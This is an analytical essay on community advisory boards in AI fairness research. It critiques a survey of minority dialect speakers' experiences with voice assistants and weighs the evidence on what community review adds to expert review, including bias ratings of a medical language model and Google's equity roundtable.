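| 19 | Whether the respondent would pay for a service that recognises diverse dialects and "helps in undoing bias" | Five ways of paying, or "Not willing to pay—I feel I should be compensated" |

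The first item lets people describe their speech without accepting that they have an accent. In Atlanta, the answers ranged from "Southern black slang" and "city accent and use AAVE" (African American Vernacular English) to "almost proper English". Some people answered "well" or "fluent", perhaps because they thought the researchers were asking how good their English was.

The second item asks about ethnicity or cultural background, so respondents had thought about their ethnicity before anyone asked whether technology ignored it.

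### Who answered

The team collected answers between July 2023 and August 2025 at four sites. It recruited 494 people and analysed answers from the 215 who belonged to the intended groups and had answered nearly everything. Liang and Wassink don't say how many of the other 279 were outside those groups and how many gave up partway, so it is hard to tell whether the questionnaire was too long.

| Site | People analysed | Main groups | Where the team found them |
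|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, Georgia | 86 | Black Americans from the Southeast | Community centres and a conference of Black engineers |
| Gulf Coast (Mississippi and Louisiana) | 61 | Black Americans and French Creole speakers | Word of mouth |
| Miami Beach, Florida | 43 | Caribbean Hispanic, Black Caribbean and Black American people | Students and staff at Florida International University |
| Tucson, Arizona | 25 | Native Americans, including Yaqui, Navajo and Tohono O'odham people | A Yaqui cultural centre and a university centre for Native American students |

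Respondents could talk to an interviewer or fill in the questionnaire online. The paper combines the two sets of answers, although people may be less willing to tell an interviewer that a machine makes them feel inadequate.

Engineers and university students probably know more about technology than their neighbours. The average age was 23 in Miami Beach and 34 on the Gulf Coast, and women made up 76% of the Tucson group but only 33% of the Gulf Coast group. A difference between two sites could therefore come from age, sex, education or recruitment as easily as from dialect. Liang and Wassink acknowledge that the samples aren't random and report the differences without statistical tests.

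All 215 also said they used voice technology regularly, so the study did not include people who had given up on it, perhaps because it never worked for them.

The survey had no comparison group of people who speak the kind of English that the software handles best. Everyone has to repeat themselves to a voice assistant now and then, and the survey can't show that these respondents did so more often than white Americans with mainstream accents. That comparison requires studies of error rates, but the survey can describe what the errors are like for the people who get more of them.

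### What people reported

The main results varied a good deal from site to site:

| | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology doesn't seem to consider my background | 44.2% | 52.5% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| It takes what I say out of context | 37.2% | 47.5% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 51.2% |
| Speaking clearly enough takes too much physical effort | 27.9% | 37.7% | 39.5% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
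| I feel self-conscious about how I speak | 17.4% | 36.1% | 25.6% | 44.0% | 27.4% |
| I repeat what I said | 87.2% | 75.4% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| I just stop using it | 47.7% | 36.1% | 55.8% | 80.0% | 49.8% |
| I would give voice samples or feedback | 61.9% | 85.2% | 88.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| I would pay for a better service | 58.8% | 81.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% | 63.3% |

Liang and Wassink describe the 53.5% in the first row as reporting "cultural/ethnic/racial exclusion". That label is stronger than the statement people ticked, which was that the technology didn't seem to take their background into consideration. Someone could tick it because their phone gets a cousin's name wrong, without feeling excluded more broadly.

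Listing the statement as an option may have raised the share of people who chose it. Someone who had only ever thought "this thing is useless" might tick it because it seems plausible. It is also the first of the four options in the appendix, and people filling in a form tend to favour options near the top. The overall percentages fall in the same order as the options in the appendix. Order can't be the whole explanation, though, because the second option was more popular than the first in Miami Beach and Tucson.

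The 53.5% also combines answers to two versions of the item. The Atlanta questionnaire offered nine options, and the later one offered four. Atlanta had the lowest percentage for all four shared options, which could be a real difference or could mean that people ticked each option less often when they had more to choose from. At the three sites that used the four-option version, 77 of 129 people (59.7%) chose the statement about background.

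In April 2024, the UW Sociolinguistics Lab listed five of the Atlanta options with their shares. The two most common, which later respondents never saw, were that voice technologies "force me to change the way I talk" (23%) and force people to repeat themselves (21%). The statement about background followed at 20%. The five shares add up to 100%, so they are presumably shares of ticks, not of respondents. If the proportions stayed the same in the final sample, about half of the Atlanta respondents ticked the option about changing how they talk, compared with the 44.2% who ticked the one about background. Exclusion was therefore probably not the most common complaint in Atlanta.

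The open answers are better evidence that the complaint is real, because they include specific examples that a tick-box is unlikely to have prompted. A Gulf Coast respondent said that Siri calls the wrong person when asked for contacts whose names have "black cultural roots". A Miami Beach respondent whose family came from Guyana wanted a "Caribbean Alexa" that understood Caribbean Creole. An Atlanta respondent reported trouble with "writer" and "rider".

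But it may have prompted some of them. Anyone who ticked the statement about background got a follow-up question asking for a time when this had happened. Liang and Wassink also don't count how many people raised race, culture or dialect in their own words. Item 11 would be the best place to count, because it asks for a memorable experience before any question has mentioned dialect. Two people coded the answers for each dialect, and the researchers required them to agree closely, so a count should be feasible. It would give a cautious minimum to compare with the 53.5%.

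Liang and Wassink say the 49.8% who chose "I just stop using it" had completely stopped using the technology, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of regular users. Respondents were choosing what they do to fix or deal with a problem, and the other answers included speaking louder and finishing the task by hand. Many probably meant that they give up on that attempt and type instead. Item 10 was directly about which devices people had stopped using and why, but the paper gives no figures for it.

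Liang and Wassink single out Tucson, where 20 of 25 people (80%) chose this answer, as evidence that speakers of Indigenous languages and varieties face particularly severe exclusion. That may be true, but even a random sample that small would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

On item 17, 81% of respondents said they expected the technology to understand them at least 75% of the time. Liang and Wassink see a gap between high expectations and poor experiences. But "expect" can mean "think I am entitled to" or "think will happen". Respondents who meant the second were saying that the software usually works for them, which is nearly the opposite of the researchers' reading. A few cognitive interviews would probably have exposed this ambiguity.

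The survey also had no question about how often the technology did understand people, so there is no number to compare with the 81%. The closest item was an answer option in Atlanta, which said that voice technologies don't work for the respondent's accent or dialect "most or all of the time", and the team dropped it for the other sites.

Three-quarters of respondents said yes to item 18a, which Liang and Wassink report as willingness to contribute voice samples. Because the item was worded "voice samples or feedback", a person willing to give feedback but not a recording could also say yes. The item did not mention payment, who would own the recordings or what else someone might do with them. In Atlanta, 31% chose "maybe", an option that included the words "I would need more information".

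Item 20 asked, "Would you like to contribute your voice to our database?" and sent people who agreed to a recording page. The number who then made a recording would be a better measure than a promise to do so, but the paper doesn't report it.

The project's funding helps explain the item about paying. Wassink's CV (2024) lists a $50,000 grant from a University of Washington innovation fund, awarded in 2023 under the title "SocioLx Solutions". The lab's slides call the Atlanta trip "customer discovery", a business term for finding out whether anyone wants a product before building it. There is nothing wrong with asking about payment, but the item describes a product that helps to undo bias, and it isn't easy to say no to that.

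Respondents could refuse to pay only by choosing "Not willing to pay—I feel I should be compensated". Someone who didn't want to spend the money, or didn't want the product, also had to say they should be compensated. The wording may have affected the qualitative findings too. Liang and Wassink quote an Atlanta respondent who "insisted" that "I feel I should be compensated", and treat this as a rejection of unpaid work. The quote matches the answer option's wording, so the respondent may only have ticked a box.

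### Knowing better and still feeling at fault

In their answers to the open-ended questions, people said that voice technology was not made for speakers like them, yet they blamed themselves when it failed.

One Tucson respondent, whose first language is Navajo, described an automatic "feeling of inferiority" and a sense that the technology was "not something that was made for me". They said it never occurred to them that something was wrong with the machine. Their first reaction was always "what am I doing wrong", even though "it's really not your fault". Another person in Tucson asked, "why am I the only one struggling with this". An Atlanta respondent wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

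To explain this, Liang and Wassink draw on research by Bhattacharyya and Berdahl, who studied women of colour at work. When someone overlooked these women or ignored their cultural identity, it was often unclear what had happened, and the women tended to feel shame and blame themselves. When a colleague confused them with someone else or treated them as exotic, the slight was clearer and they were more likely to get angry. A speech recognition error is also ambiguous, because the room may have been noisy or the speaker may have mumbled, and the software doesn't show what caused the error.

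This fits another pattern in the answers, the effort people put into being understood. People who can make speech recognition work by changing their voice have some reason to conclude that their voice was the problem. One Gulf Coast respondent said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Another had to speak slowly, as if "talking to a foreigner", and felt awkward about it. At the three sites with the later questionnaire, 72.9% said they speak louder, 71.3% slow down and 66.7% enunciate more.

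The paper gives little idea of how common self-blame is. Liang and Wassink write that "many" participants blamed themselves, but they give no number and quote only 16 of the 215 participants. Of those quoted, only the Navajo speaker clearly expresses both halves of the paradox. The paper reports the most self-blame on the Gulf Coast, but its passage on the subject quotes two people from Tucson and one from Atlanta. Feeling self-conscious, the closest item with numbers, was highest in Tucson.

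Still, a few clear statements are enough to show that the reaction exists, which an error rate could not have revealed. A later survey could measure it by asking people directly, for example, whom or what they blame when a voice assistant gets their words wrong.

### What the board changed

Liang and Wassink say they used the board's feedback, but they don't list any comments or changes. The dissertation describes the review in the same words. The appendix contains the finished questionnaire but not the draft the board saw, so a reader can't compare the two.

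It is possible to compare the Atlanta version with the later one, using the appendix and the lab's slides. The first two rows of this table rely on the slides, which may have shortened the questions:

| | Atlanta | Later sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Whether the person identified as Black or African American | An open question about which terms the person uses |
| Item 13 | Trouble with "your dialect or accent" | Trouble with "your way of speaking (dialect, accent or language)" |
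| Item 14 | Nine options | Four of the nine |
| Item 15a | One option for changing how you speak or code-switching (moving between varieties of a language) | Separate options for changing words, slowing down, enunciating and speaking louder |
| Finishing the task by hand | A challenge in item 14 | A way of coping in item 15a |

These changes are sensible, but they probably didn't come from the board. The first two were necessary because many of the later respondents were not Black, and some had grown up speaking another language. The new options in item 15a closely match what Atlanta respondents had written under "other". According to the slides, these respondents said they switched to typing, spoke more slowly, enunciated, yelled or rephrased. Liang and Wassink say they made the changes after Atlanta to get the information they were looking for, and they don't mention the board.

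The board may have improved the questionnaire before that. A good board would ask for something like the open question about how people speak. But Wassink had co-written a 2021 paper on how linguists should collect information about race and ethnicity, and may not have needed the suggestion. Readers can't tell from the finished questionnaire alone which ideas came from the board and which came from an expert.

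Some problems remained after the review, such as the two meanings of "expect" and the refusal to pay that also serves as a request for compensation. The slides show that the payment question was already in the Atlanta version. A member may have objected to asking Black people whether they would pay extra to be understood, or the whole board may have thought it a fair question. A one-page change log in the appendix would have shown which happened.

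The questionnaire also has no question about whether people want software to understand their dialect better. Perhaps nobody on the board raised this, even though facial recognition and surveillance were on its list of topics. The board's organisers had already committed to improving speech recognition. Cunningham and colleagues planned for the board to help design a virtual assistant that would represent Black American English, and their next project was an assistant for mobile banking.

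### Whether the board saw it before Atlanta

None of the sources gives a date for the board's review, and the dates they do give are hard to reconcile. Liang and Wassink say that data collection began in July 2023, starting in Atlanta, but the lab's slides date the Atlanta fieldwork to 17–23 March, evidently in 2024. The board first met in October 2023 and was about two-thirds of the way through its term by the following March.

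If the team was already collecting answers in July 2023, the board can't have reviewed the questionnaire before the first answers came in. If collection really started with the March trip, the board had about five months to comment. The paper mentions that Atlanta was the first site just after it describes the board's review. That may mean the review came first, but the paper may not be describing events in strict order. The slides don't mention the board, but that is only weak evidence because they were for a short talk at a lab meeting.

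How much the board could have contributed depends on when it reviewed the questionnaire. If it did so before anyone answered it, all respondents saw questions that the board had seen in some form, but the team still had to fix several of them after Atlanta. If the review came later, 86 of the 215 respondents (40%) answered questions that the board had not yet seen.

### Respondents the board did not represent

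The board consisted of Black organisations in Seattle, and nobody in the study came from Seattle. Its members had most in common with the respondents in Atlanta, though a Seattle resident might still not think of the problems that a Southern accent causes. They had less in common with French Creole speakers in Louisiana or Caribbean Hispanic students in Miami Beach, and least with the Native American respondents in Tucson.

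A question about "dialect or accent" may work well for a Black board reviewing questions for Black respondents, but it is a poor fit for someone who grew up speaking Navajo and learned English second. The team added "language" to the item at some point, but the later version still offered the Tucson respondents only four challenges, all carried over from a list first used with Black respondents in Atlanta. If Native American speakers have a problem with voice technology that Black speakers don't share, they could report it only in the open answers.

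A Native American reviewer might also have had more to say about the invitation to contribute recordings to the team's database. Community leaders helped choose the final wording of the survey of American Indian and Alaska Native adults by Hiratsuka and colleagues. Wassink's team recruited through a Yaqui cultural centre and a Native American student centre, so it had people to ask. Liang and Wassink don't say whether anyone at either centre read the questions in advance.

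Wassink's experience may have made up for some of this. The CV includes years of research on Jamaican Creole and on the English of the Yakama people, and a talk to the Yakama Nation's tribal council in July 2024. But the Yakama live in Washington State, more than a thousand miles from Tucson, and a linguist who knows how people speak can still misjudge which questions they would find insulting or irrelevant.

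Tucson had the highest rates for all four challenges and for giving up. Liang and Wassink base one of their stronger conclusions on those figures, but the Tucson group was the smallest and the one least familiar to the board that reviewed the questions. Adding a board in each city would have been expensive. Showing the questions to four or five local people before each round would have cost very little, and the team was already revising the questionnaire after Atlanta.

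## What community review adds to review by experts alone

A finished questionnaire rarely shows which improvements came from a board and which from an expert. To find out what a board adds, someone has to compare the two. Community review might reveal harms that experts miss, make questions easier to understand, help with recruitment and trust, or make decisions more legitimate. Only the first of these possible gains has much evidence from fairness work:

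| Possible gain | Best evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that experts miss | Experts and members of the public judged the same chatbot answers | Fairness research |
| Clearer questions | Researchers tried expert panels and cognitive interviews on the same questions | Survey research |
| Easier recruitment, more trust | A meta-analysis of public involvement in clinical trials | Health research |
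| More legitimate decisions | Board members described their own influence | Health research |

None of this evidence sets a standing board against a panel of experts with the same time and budget.

### Harms that experts miss

The most direct comparison comes from Google. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked three groups to judge answers from Med-PaLM 2, a language model for medical questions. The groups were 11 physicians, 9 specialists in health equity, which deals with unfair differences in health between groups, and 262 US consumers from survey panels who had no professional training in either subject. All of them used a form to record whether an answer was biased and in what way, such as using a stereotype or leaving out causes of poor health that patients can't control.

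Physicians, equity specialists and consumers rated answers to the same 240 questions, 100 of which came from a collection written to provoke biased answers. The physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and the equity specialists in 22%. When the researchers took each group's majority verdict on each answer, consumers reported bias more often than either group of experts. Among consumers, younger people reported more bias than older people, and Black people more than white people.

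The gap between the two expert groups shows that "expert review" can mean very different things. The gap also depended on the questions. On the seven collections that the team assembled to test for equity problems, the two groups reported bias at about the same rate (physicians in 14.1% of answers and equity specialists in 12.6%).

Pfohl and colleagues had no list of correct verdicts to check the ratings against, so they couldn't tell whether consumers reported more bias because they detected more of it. They suggest that consumers may have brought a wider range of perspectives, but may also have reported bias as a precaution when an answer required expertise. Some raters may have marked bad answers as biased because the form didn't ask about other kinds of quality.

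Suppose that 20 out of 200 answers really are biased, and that the two groups report the following:

| | Experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reported as biased | 16 | 50 |
| Really biased | 12 | 17 |
| False alarms | 4 | 33 |

The consumers find five more biased answers than the experts, but someone has to check 50 answers instead of 16. The extra checking is worthwhile if a missed bias could lead to the wrong treatment, but not if the worst result is a clumsy sentence. In the real study, nobody knows how the extra reports would divide between the last two rows.

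Pfohl and colleagues used nine questions that earlier researchers had written to test for known racial misconceptions in medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and white patients have different skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists reported it. Most of the raters also accepted answers that recommended older formulas for kidney function, which adjust for race, over newer ones that don't. These results show that experts can miss known errors, but consumers didn't rate the nine questions, and few of them would have recognised an outdated kidney formula.

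The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the choice of reviewers. If each of five reviewers independently has a one in five chance of noticing a bias, a majority will notice it only about 6% of the time, but at least one reviewer will notice it about 67% of the time. A board that records only what most members agree on may therefore lose the comments that make it useful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar argument from a study in which demographic groups rated the same chatbot replies differently. Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than white participants did. A majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm, although the ratings for emotional awareness show that a minority's verdict isn't always harsher.

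Insiders and outsiders sometimes hardly differ in their judgments. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), members of particular communities and outsiders labelled posts from those communities' Reddit forums and reported distress at nearly identical rates. Insiders with some context were slightly more likely than outsiders to match their community's overall judgment (odds ratio 1.18, where 1 means no difference). If outsiders matched it 70% of the time, these insiders would match it about 73% of the time. Insiders who had only briefly seen the forum did about as well as those who already knew it.

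The exception was the veterans' community, where outsiders labelled posts as seeking support far more often than veterans did. Perhaps the outsiders expected veterans to be troubled. A reviewer from the community would have helped by pointing out that a supposed problem wasn't one, rather than by finding a problem outsiders had missed.

These were all individual ratings, whereas board members discuss their views with each other. Discussion might help members explain a harm that others had overlooked, or it might persuade the one person who noticed it to keep quiet. A rating form also limits what people can report. *Envisioning Equitable Speech Technologies for Black Older Adults* (Brewer and Harrington, 2023) drew on design workshops and interviews with 16 people and found tensions between the goals of making voice technology fair, inclusive and representative. For example, a voice assistant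 might understand an older Black woman well but answer in a "Black" voice that she considers a caricature. Researchers would struggle to learn that from a tick-box for bias, but they could learn it from interviews without forming a board.

### A study of speech errors without a board

Research on speech recognition offers a rough test of whether a board is necessary. Five years before Liang and Wassink published their survey, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) studied the same kind of experience in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*. They don't mention an advisory board, but their fourth recommendation, which they call the most important, is that developers involve African American communities early and often through CBPR.

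Mengesha and colleagues paid 30 African American users of voice technology $150 each to keep a diary for two weeks. Participants recorded what they were trying to do, how it went and how they felt, and re-enacted a bad experience on video. Twenty-eight of the 30 said they changed the way they spoke to be understood. Errors left 23 people frustrated and 10 anxious. The researchers concluded that participants felt the technology "was not made for them".

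So researchers could reach the central finding without a board. But they had relevant expertise, since Mengesha is a linguist who had also worked on the Koenecke study of error rates. A team of speech engineers might not have thought to ask the same question.

The studies differ more on self-blame, which Liang and Wassink stress but don't count. Most of the diary participants blamed the technology, while five of the 30 blamed the way they had spoken, such as speaking too fast. Neither study shows how common self-blame is among African Americans. To join the diary study, people had to say that errors happened because of the way they speak, which could mean "I speak badly" or "the software can't handle my accent". A board might have noticed this ambiguity, but a cognitive interview would probably have found it too.

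In their discussion, the researchers write that participants attributed errors to their race rather than to the system, but their results show that most people attributed them to the technology. When asked which personal attributes came to mind after an error, six people named race and six named their region or location.

The comparison can't show what the Seattle board added, because Liang and Wassink surveyed more people, from more groups, about newer products, and could learn from the earlier work. The difference in method probably had a bigger effect on what people reported. People record an error in a diary soon after it happens, but they have to remember it to report it in a questionnaire.

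### Questions that respondents understand better

*Survey Pretesting* (1994), by Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair, is the classic comparison of methods for checking the wording of questions. They ran repeated trials of four methods on a single questionnaire: ordinary pretests, coding of how interviewers and respondents behave, cognitive interviews and expert panels. The expert panels found the most problems, at the lowest cost. This result counts against the assumption that ordinary respondents will always notice what professionals overlook.

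But a long list of problems may include some that never trouble a respondent. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau tested this more directly in *Evaluating Survey Questions* (2012). They ranked 15 items, in sets of three meant to measure the same thing, by several methods, including expert ratings, cognitive interviews and statistical estimates of validity (how well an item measures what it should). The rankings often differed. Those from cognitive interviews matched the validity estimates fairly well, while those from expert ratings were closer to the results of a statistical model of how often people answer wrongly. Experts and respondents therefore seem to notice different faults, which is a reason to use both.

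Neither study included a community board. People in cognitive interviews resemble the eventual respondents, but each explains only their own answers, and nobody asks them to speak for a group or choose new wording. The closest evidence on lay reviewers comes from the Hong Kong questionnaire on healthy eating. More of its items failed lay review than expert review, but the researchers didn't test whether respondents understood the revised items better.

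There is even less evidence on what community review adds to fairness evaluations. Experts who share the researchers' background may be especially likely to miss wording that Black and white respondents understand differently. This is a plausible argument for a community advisory board, but none of these studies tested it.

### Recruitment and trust

The best numbers on recruitment come from medicine. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention in clinical trials* (Crocker et al., 2018) combined 19 studies that compared enrolment with and without some form of public involvement. Involvement raised the odds of enrolling by 16% (95% confidence interval 1% to 34%). If 30% of the people invited to a trial would normally join, about 33% would join with public involvement, with a plausible range from just over 30% to about 36%.

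The effect seemed much larger when the people involved had lived with the condition under study. Their involvement was associated with an odds ratio of 3.14, compared with 1.07 for other involvement. This supports choosing members for their experience rather than recruiting any willing member of the public, but the finding came from an exploratory comparison between studies that may have differed in other ways. Some projects also made other changes at the same time, so involvement may not explain the whole effect. There was too little evidence to draw a conclusion about whether participants stayed in trials.

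Applying these figures to fairness research takes some guesswork. A patient deciding whether to join a drug trial weighs risks that someone filling in a questionnaire about Siri doesn't face. But a request for voice recordings may worry people whose speech could identify them, and a trusted local organisation could help more with that request than with an anonymous questionnaire.

Boards advise on recruitment. In Milwaukee, a mostly African American board for dementia research advised 27 projects between 2019 and 2024 on matters including study design, outreach and keeping participants. *Fostering Bi‐directional ADRD Health Equity Research* (Green‐Harris, Houston and colleagues, 2025) describes this work and the members' satisfaction with it, but doesn't compare enrolment in these projects with enrolment in similar projects without a board.

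More trust isn't always good either. A board may help a careful team overcome undeserved suspicion, but it can also help a careless team gain trust it hasn't earned. An evaluator who measures only whether people trust the research more will count both as successes.

### More legitimate decisions

Community review can make a decision more legitimate even if it doesn't make it more accurate. If a city's emergency line uses speech recognition, the people who risk being misunderstood have a claim to help decide how many errors are acceptable, even if they wouldn't spot more errors than an engineer would. But their review adds little if they can't influence the decision.

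Board members can at least report whether they felt they had influence. The HEALing Communities Study, a trial of ways to reduce overdose deaths in the United States, required a statewide advisory board in each of its four states. In *Community advisory board members' perspectives on their contributions*, Bosak, Drainoni and colleagues (2023) analysed 33 survey responses and 32 interviews with members of the Massachusetts and New York boards, collected during the boards' first nine months. The two boards together had 53 members, including officials, health workers and people who use drugs.

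Members were strongly committed to reducing overdoses and praised the people who ran their meetings. More than half considered the research team open and truthful. Members were less satisfied with their influence on the study, how the researchers shared power, and communication between the board and the communities it represented. Many had expected to help carry out the work, but the researchers wanted strategic advice. One member wished the meetings would "have more substance", with real opportunities for feedback.

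Some members also doubted that they had anything to offer. They kept quiet because they didn't follow the discussion or because others seemed more expert. This was slightly more common among people with personal experience of addiction, so a mixed board can lose the knowledge it was supposed to add. Calls between meetings helped people speak up. One board later created small subcommittees and gave members direct contact with parts of the research team, and members found those roles more useful than general discussion.

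This evidence is good on how advising felt but weak on what the boards achieved. It covers only the first months, most of them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the study's own staff conducted the interviews. Only 43% of the New York members answered the survey, compared with 87% in Massachusetts. Bosak and colleagues did include board members among their authors and published results unflattering to the research team.

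People outside the board might judge a decision differently from board members. A member who spent a year arguing with researchers may be frustrated by a compromise that the public would find reasonable, or proud of one that the public would reject. To measure legitimacy, researchers also need to ask separately about the decision and the people who made it, because opinions of the two can differ, as one volunteer's did in the food-donation study.

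### Google's roundtable of equity specialists

Companies can also consult people from organisations that work on inequality, an option between a community board and a panel of engineers. Google started the Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR) in 2019. Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues (2023) describe its first four years in *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)*. Nine of the paper's 17 authors worked at Google, and the other eight were at universities, non-profits and similar organisations. Those eight included Eliza McCullough, who also co-wrote Partnership on AI's guidelines on demographic data.

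Google chose members for their ability to analyse evidence, their applied interest in fairness and their range of fields, which included education, law, criminal justice, disability, economic development and health. Some had also experienced the harms they studied, but the company selected them as researchers and leaders of organisations. EARR is therefore closer to expert review than the Seattle board was, although both worked through organisations. The paper uses "community" partly to mean the group of experts itself.

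The roundtable met quarterly at first and discussed general topics such as human rights and risk assessment. It later turned to specific products, and the paper describes these meetings as monthly in one place and "bi-monthly" in another. A typical review went like this:

1. A product team brought a question to the Google staff who ran the roundtable, such as which harms to fix first.
2. The staff helped the team prepare a presentation and questions for discussion.
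3. Members heard how the product worked, saw real examples and learned about failures the team already knew of.
4. Members and the team discussed who might be harmed and what could reduce the harm.
5. The staff shared notes with both sides. Some teams held follow-up meetings or wrote difficult test questions based on the discussion.

Google paid the members and adjusted the rate over time, but the paper doesn't give the amount. The roundtable had no veto and no formal place in the company's AI governance, although people who worked on that governance sometimes referred teams to it.

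In the clearest example of the value of community review, engineers wanted members to approve methods of estimating users' demographic groups, so that they could compare how well products worked for each group. The members asked instead whether people could trust a large technology company to hold such data at all. A statistician could have improved the estimates without considering that question. In another session, a team building an image generator wanted members to confirm that it had found the right harms. Members first explained the discrimination in areas such as health care and policing that the images might repeat.

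Smith-Loud and colleagues say that such advice can lead teams to change their data, add controls or drop a use, but they don't name a product that changed. They also hope that members who come to trust Google may pass that trust on to their communities. Google would benefit from that trust even if it didn't take the advice, so members have good reason to ask what happened to their suggestions.

The medical study by Pfohl and colleagues provides a better record. The team presented an earlier test for bias to the roundtable, and members listed possible harms, looked for gaps and commented on drafts of the new form. These discussions led the team to ask both whether an answer was biased and which kinds of bias it contained. Other changes came from reviewing Med-PaLM 2's failures, which led the team to add a category for answers that accept a question's prejudiced premise, and from trial ratings,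 which led it to separate inaccurate answers from ones that left people out.

Raters reported much more bias with the new form than physicians had with the earlier test. The roundtable may have contributed to that, but the new form also dealt only with bias, while only one of the earlier test's twelve questions about an answer's quality did. Raters who look only for bias will probably report more of it.

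It isn't clear whether the roundtable still meets. Its latest documented work seems to be its advice on the medical study published in 2024. Smith-Loud (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, described a Google team devoted to the social and human rights effects of AI. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the company's AI governance in some detail but doesn't mention the roundtable. It says internal and external experts help develop content policies, but the outside testers it names for Gemini 3 are technical evaluators and the UK AI Security Institute. The roundtable may have ended, or Google may have left it out of a short report.

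Interest in such arrangements continues. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Design Labs* (2025) reported that companies told the labs' organisers they knew they needed more civil rights and community voices. It also found that a "partnership gap" remained between the companies and civil rights advocates.

### What a fair comparison would need

Even if studies with boards produced better results, the boards might not be the reason. Researchers who form one often have more time, stronger local ties and a greater interest in people's experiences than those who don't. They may also choose different methods. *Decolonization in sexual and reproductive health research methods* (Stevens-Uninsky, Barkhad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35 studies that put communities at the centre of the work. Most had some form of advisory board, but 63% were also qualitative and 60% used interviews. If such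 studies describe people's lives in more detail than ordinary surveys do, the interviews alone could explain the difference.

The bias can also make a board look less effective than it is. A team may form a board because it expects distrust or because earlier recruitment failed. It might then enrol fewer people than a project without a board, even if the board helped a great deal.

A board also gives a study an extra round of review, and almost any extra round will find something. Suppose a panel of experts finds 12 problems in a questionnaire. A board then finds ten, including six the experts had already listed, so it adds four. But a second expert panel might have found 11, including eight from the first list, and added three. The board's advantage over hiring more experts would then be one problem instead of four. That problem could still be the most serious, so researchers would also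 need to rate how much harm each problem could do.

The overdose trial randomly assigned communities to receive its programme earlier or later, but it could not measure what community review adds to expert review because every state had a board. A trial designed to measure this could send the same draft questionnaire to two expert panels in one arm, and to one expert panel and a community board in the other, with the same hours and pay in both arms. An editor who doesn't know which comments came from the board could then revise the draft for each arm, and the researchers could randomly assign respondents to the resulting versions.

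Researchers would have to choose the outcomes in advance, such as how many people misread a question, skip it or give up. If 20% of respondents misread the version reviewed by experts alone and 12% misread the version that also had community review, the study would need about 325 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need several boards and several expert panels. With only one of each, even a survey of thousands couldn't distinguish the effect of having a board from that of one especially perceptive member.

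A fairness evaluation would need even larger samples, with enough people from every group answering each version. Testing legitimacy would require asking different people different questions. Researchers could describe a decision to affected residents who had no part in it, tell them truthfully how much power the board had, and ask whether they accept the result. The sample should include residents who would have preferred another outcome, since people readily accept a process that gave them what they wanted.

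## Limits of representation, influence and resources

The few members of a community advisory board represent many people, and researchers usually choose those members. Even if researchers choose well, they can ignore the board's advice or run out of the money and time it needs.

### Who gets a seat

In the Bronx, researchers at an academic medical centre formed a board for HIV research by inviting representatives of the community-based organisations they already worked with. Safo and colleagues (2016) interviewed 14 of its 17 members for *A place at the table*. The Bronx contains the poorest congressional district in the United States, but 11 of the 14 were current or former executive directors, and four had graduate degrees.

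A director knows things a client may not, such as how many people come in with the same problem, but also has an organisation to protect. One director complained that a researcher had asked a junior employee, instead of the organisation's head, for permission to recruit minors for a study of sexual health. Another had waited more than a year for grant money to pay staff. A member who didn't run an organisation pointed out that one study's gift cards were useless to participants because the nearest shop was two hours away by public transport.

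Three stories are too few to establish a pattern, and a former director also worried that researchers would exploit participants. But Safo and colleagues asked members about serving on boards, not about living in the community, and didn't interview the organisations' clients, who might have had different complaints.

Adding seats to a board doesn't correct the bias introduced by recruiting through local organisations. Suppose a speech recognition team wants to know whether residents would let it record them. Of 10,000 residents, 2,000 have ties to a local organisation, and 60% of those would agree, perhaps because someone they trust has vouched for the researchers. Only 30% of the other 8,000 would. That makes 3,600 people, or 36% of residents, but a board drawn from the organisations would on average be 60% in favour, whatever its size.

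Even random selection can leave out a minority view. If one resident in ten holds an opinion, a randomly chosen board of eight has a 43% chance of including nobody who shares it. In practice, invitations are not random. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) write in *Power to the People?*, a paper on participation in AI, that the people left out are typically the worst off, including those who read poorly, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks.

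Communities also disagree among themselves. In Seattle, an official group of community representatives raised concerns that police cameras would threaten civil liberties and worsen racial disparities. But The Urbanist reported in 2026 that supporters of the cameras included some parents at Rainier Beach High School, where a shooting had killed two students that January. One board member could hardly represent both views. Representation is also harder when a board is distant from the community concerned, as when a Black board in Seattle reviewed questions for Native Americans in Tucson.

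Rotating members can help a little. Fixed terms bring in new people and keep a few members from becoming permanent spokespeople, but if researchers keep recruiting through the same organisations, the replacements will come from the same 2,000 residents. Replacing everyone at once would lose what the members had learned, so it would be better to replace half of them each year.

Several boards can reveal disagreements that a single board would hide. A team studying voice assistants could meet separately with teenagers, older residents and recent immigrants, who might each want something different. Someone then has to reconcile their views. If the researcher does this, the boards have supplied better information without gaining more control.

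A wider survey shows how many people share a board's view. In the example, a random sample of 400 residents would show about 36% support for recording, give or take five points, and the team would learn that its board was unusually willing. But people who distrust researchers may ignore the survey too, and a tick-box answer doesn't show why someone refused. The team could run the survey before the board meets, so that members can discuss why residents disagree instead of assuming that most people agree with them.

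### Feeling like a token

Several of the Bronx members had sat on more than one board. "Sometimes I felt like a token," one of them said. A director described meetings where researchers set the agenda while members "nod and agree". The director wondered whether to become "a rubber stamp professional" or to object and risk not being invited again. An organisation that hopes for future grants or partnerships has a good reason to keep quiet, even if the researchers would welcome criticism.

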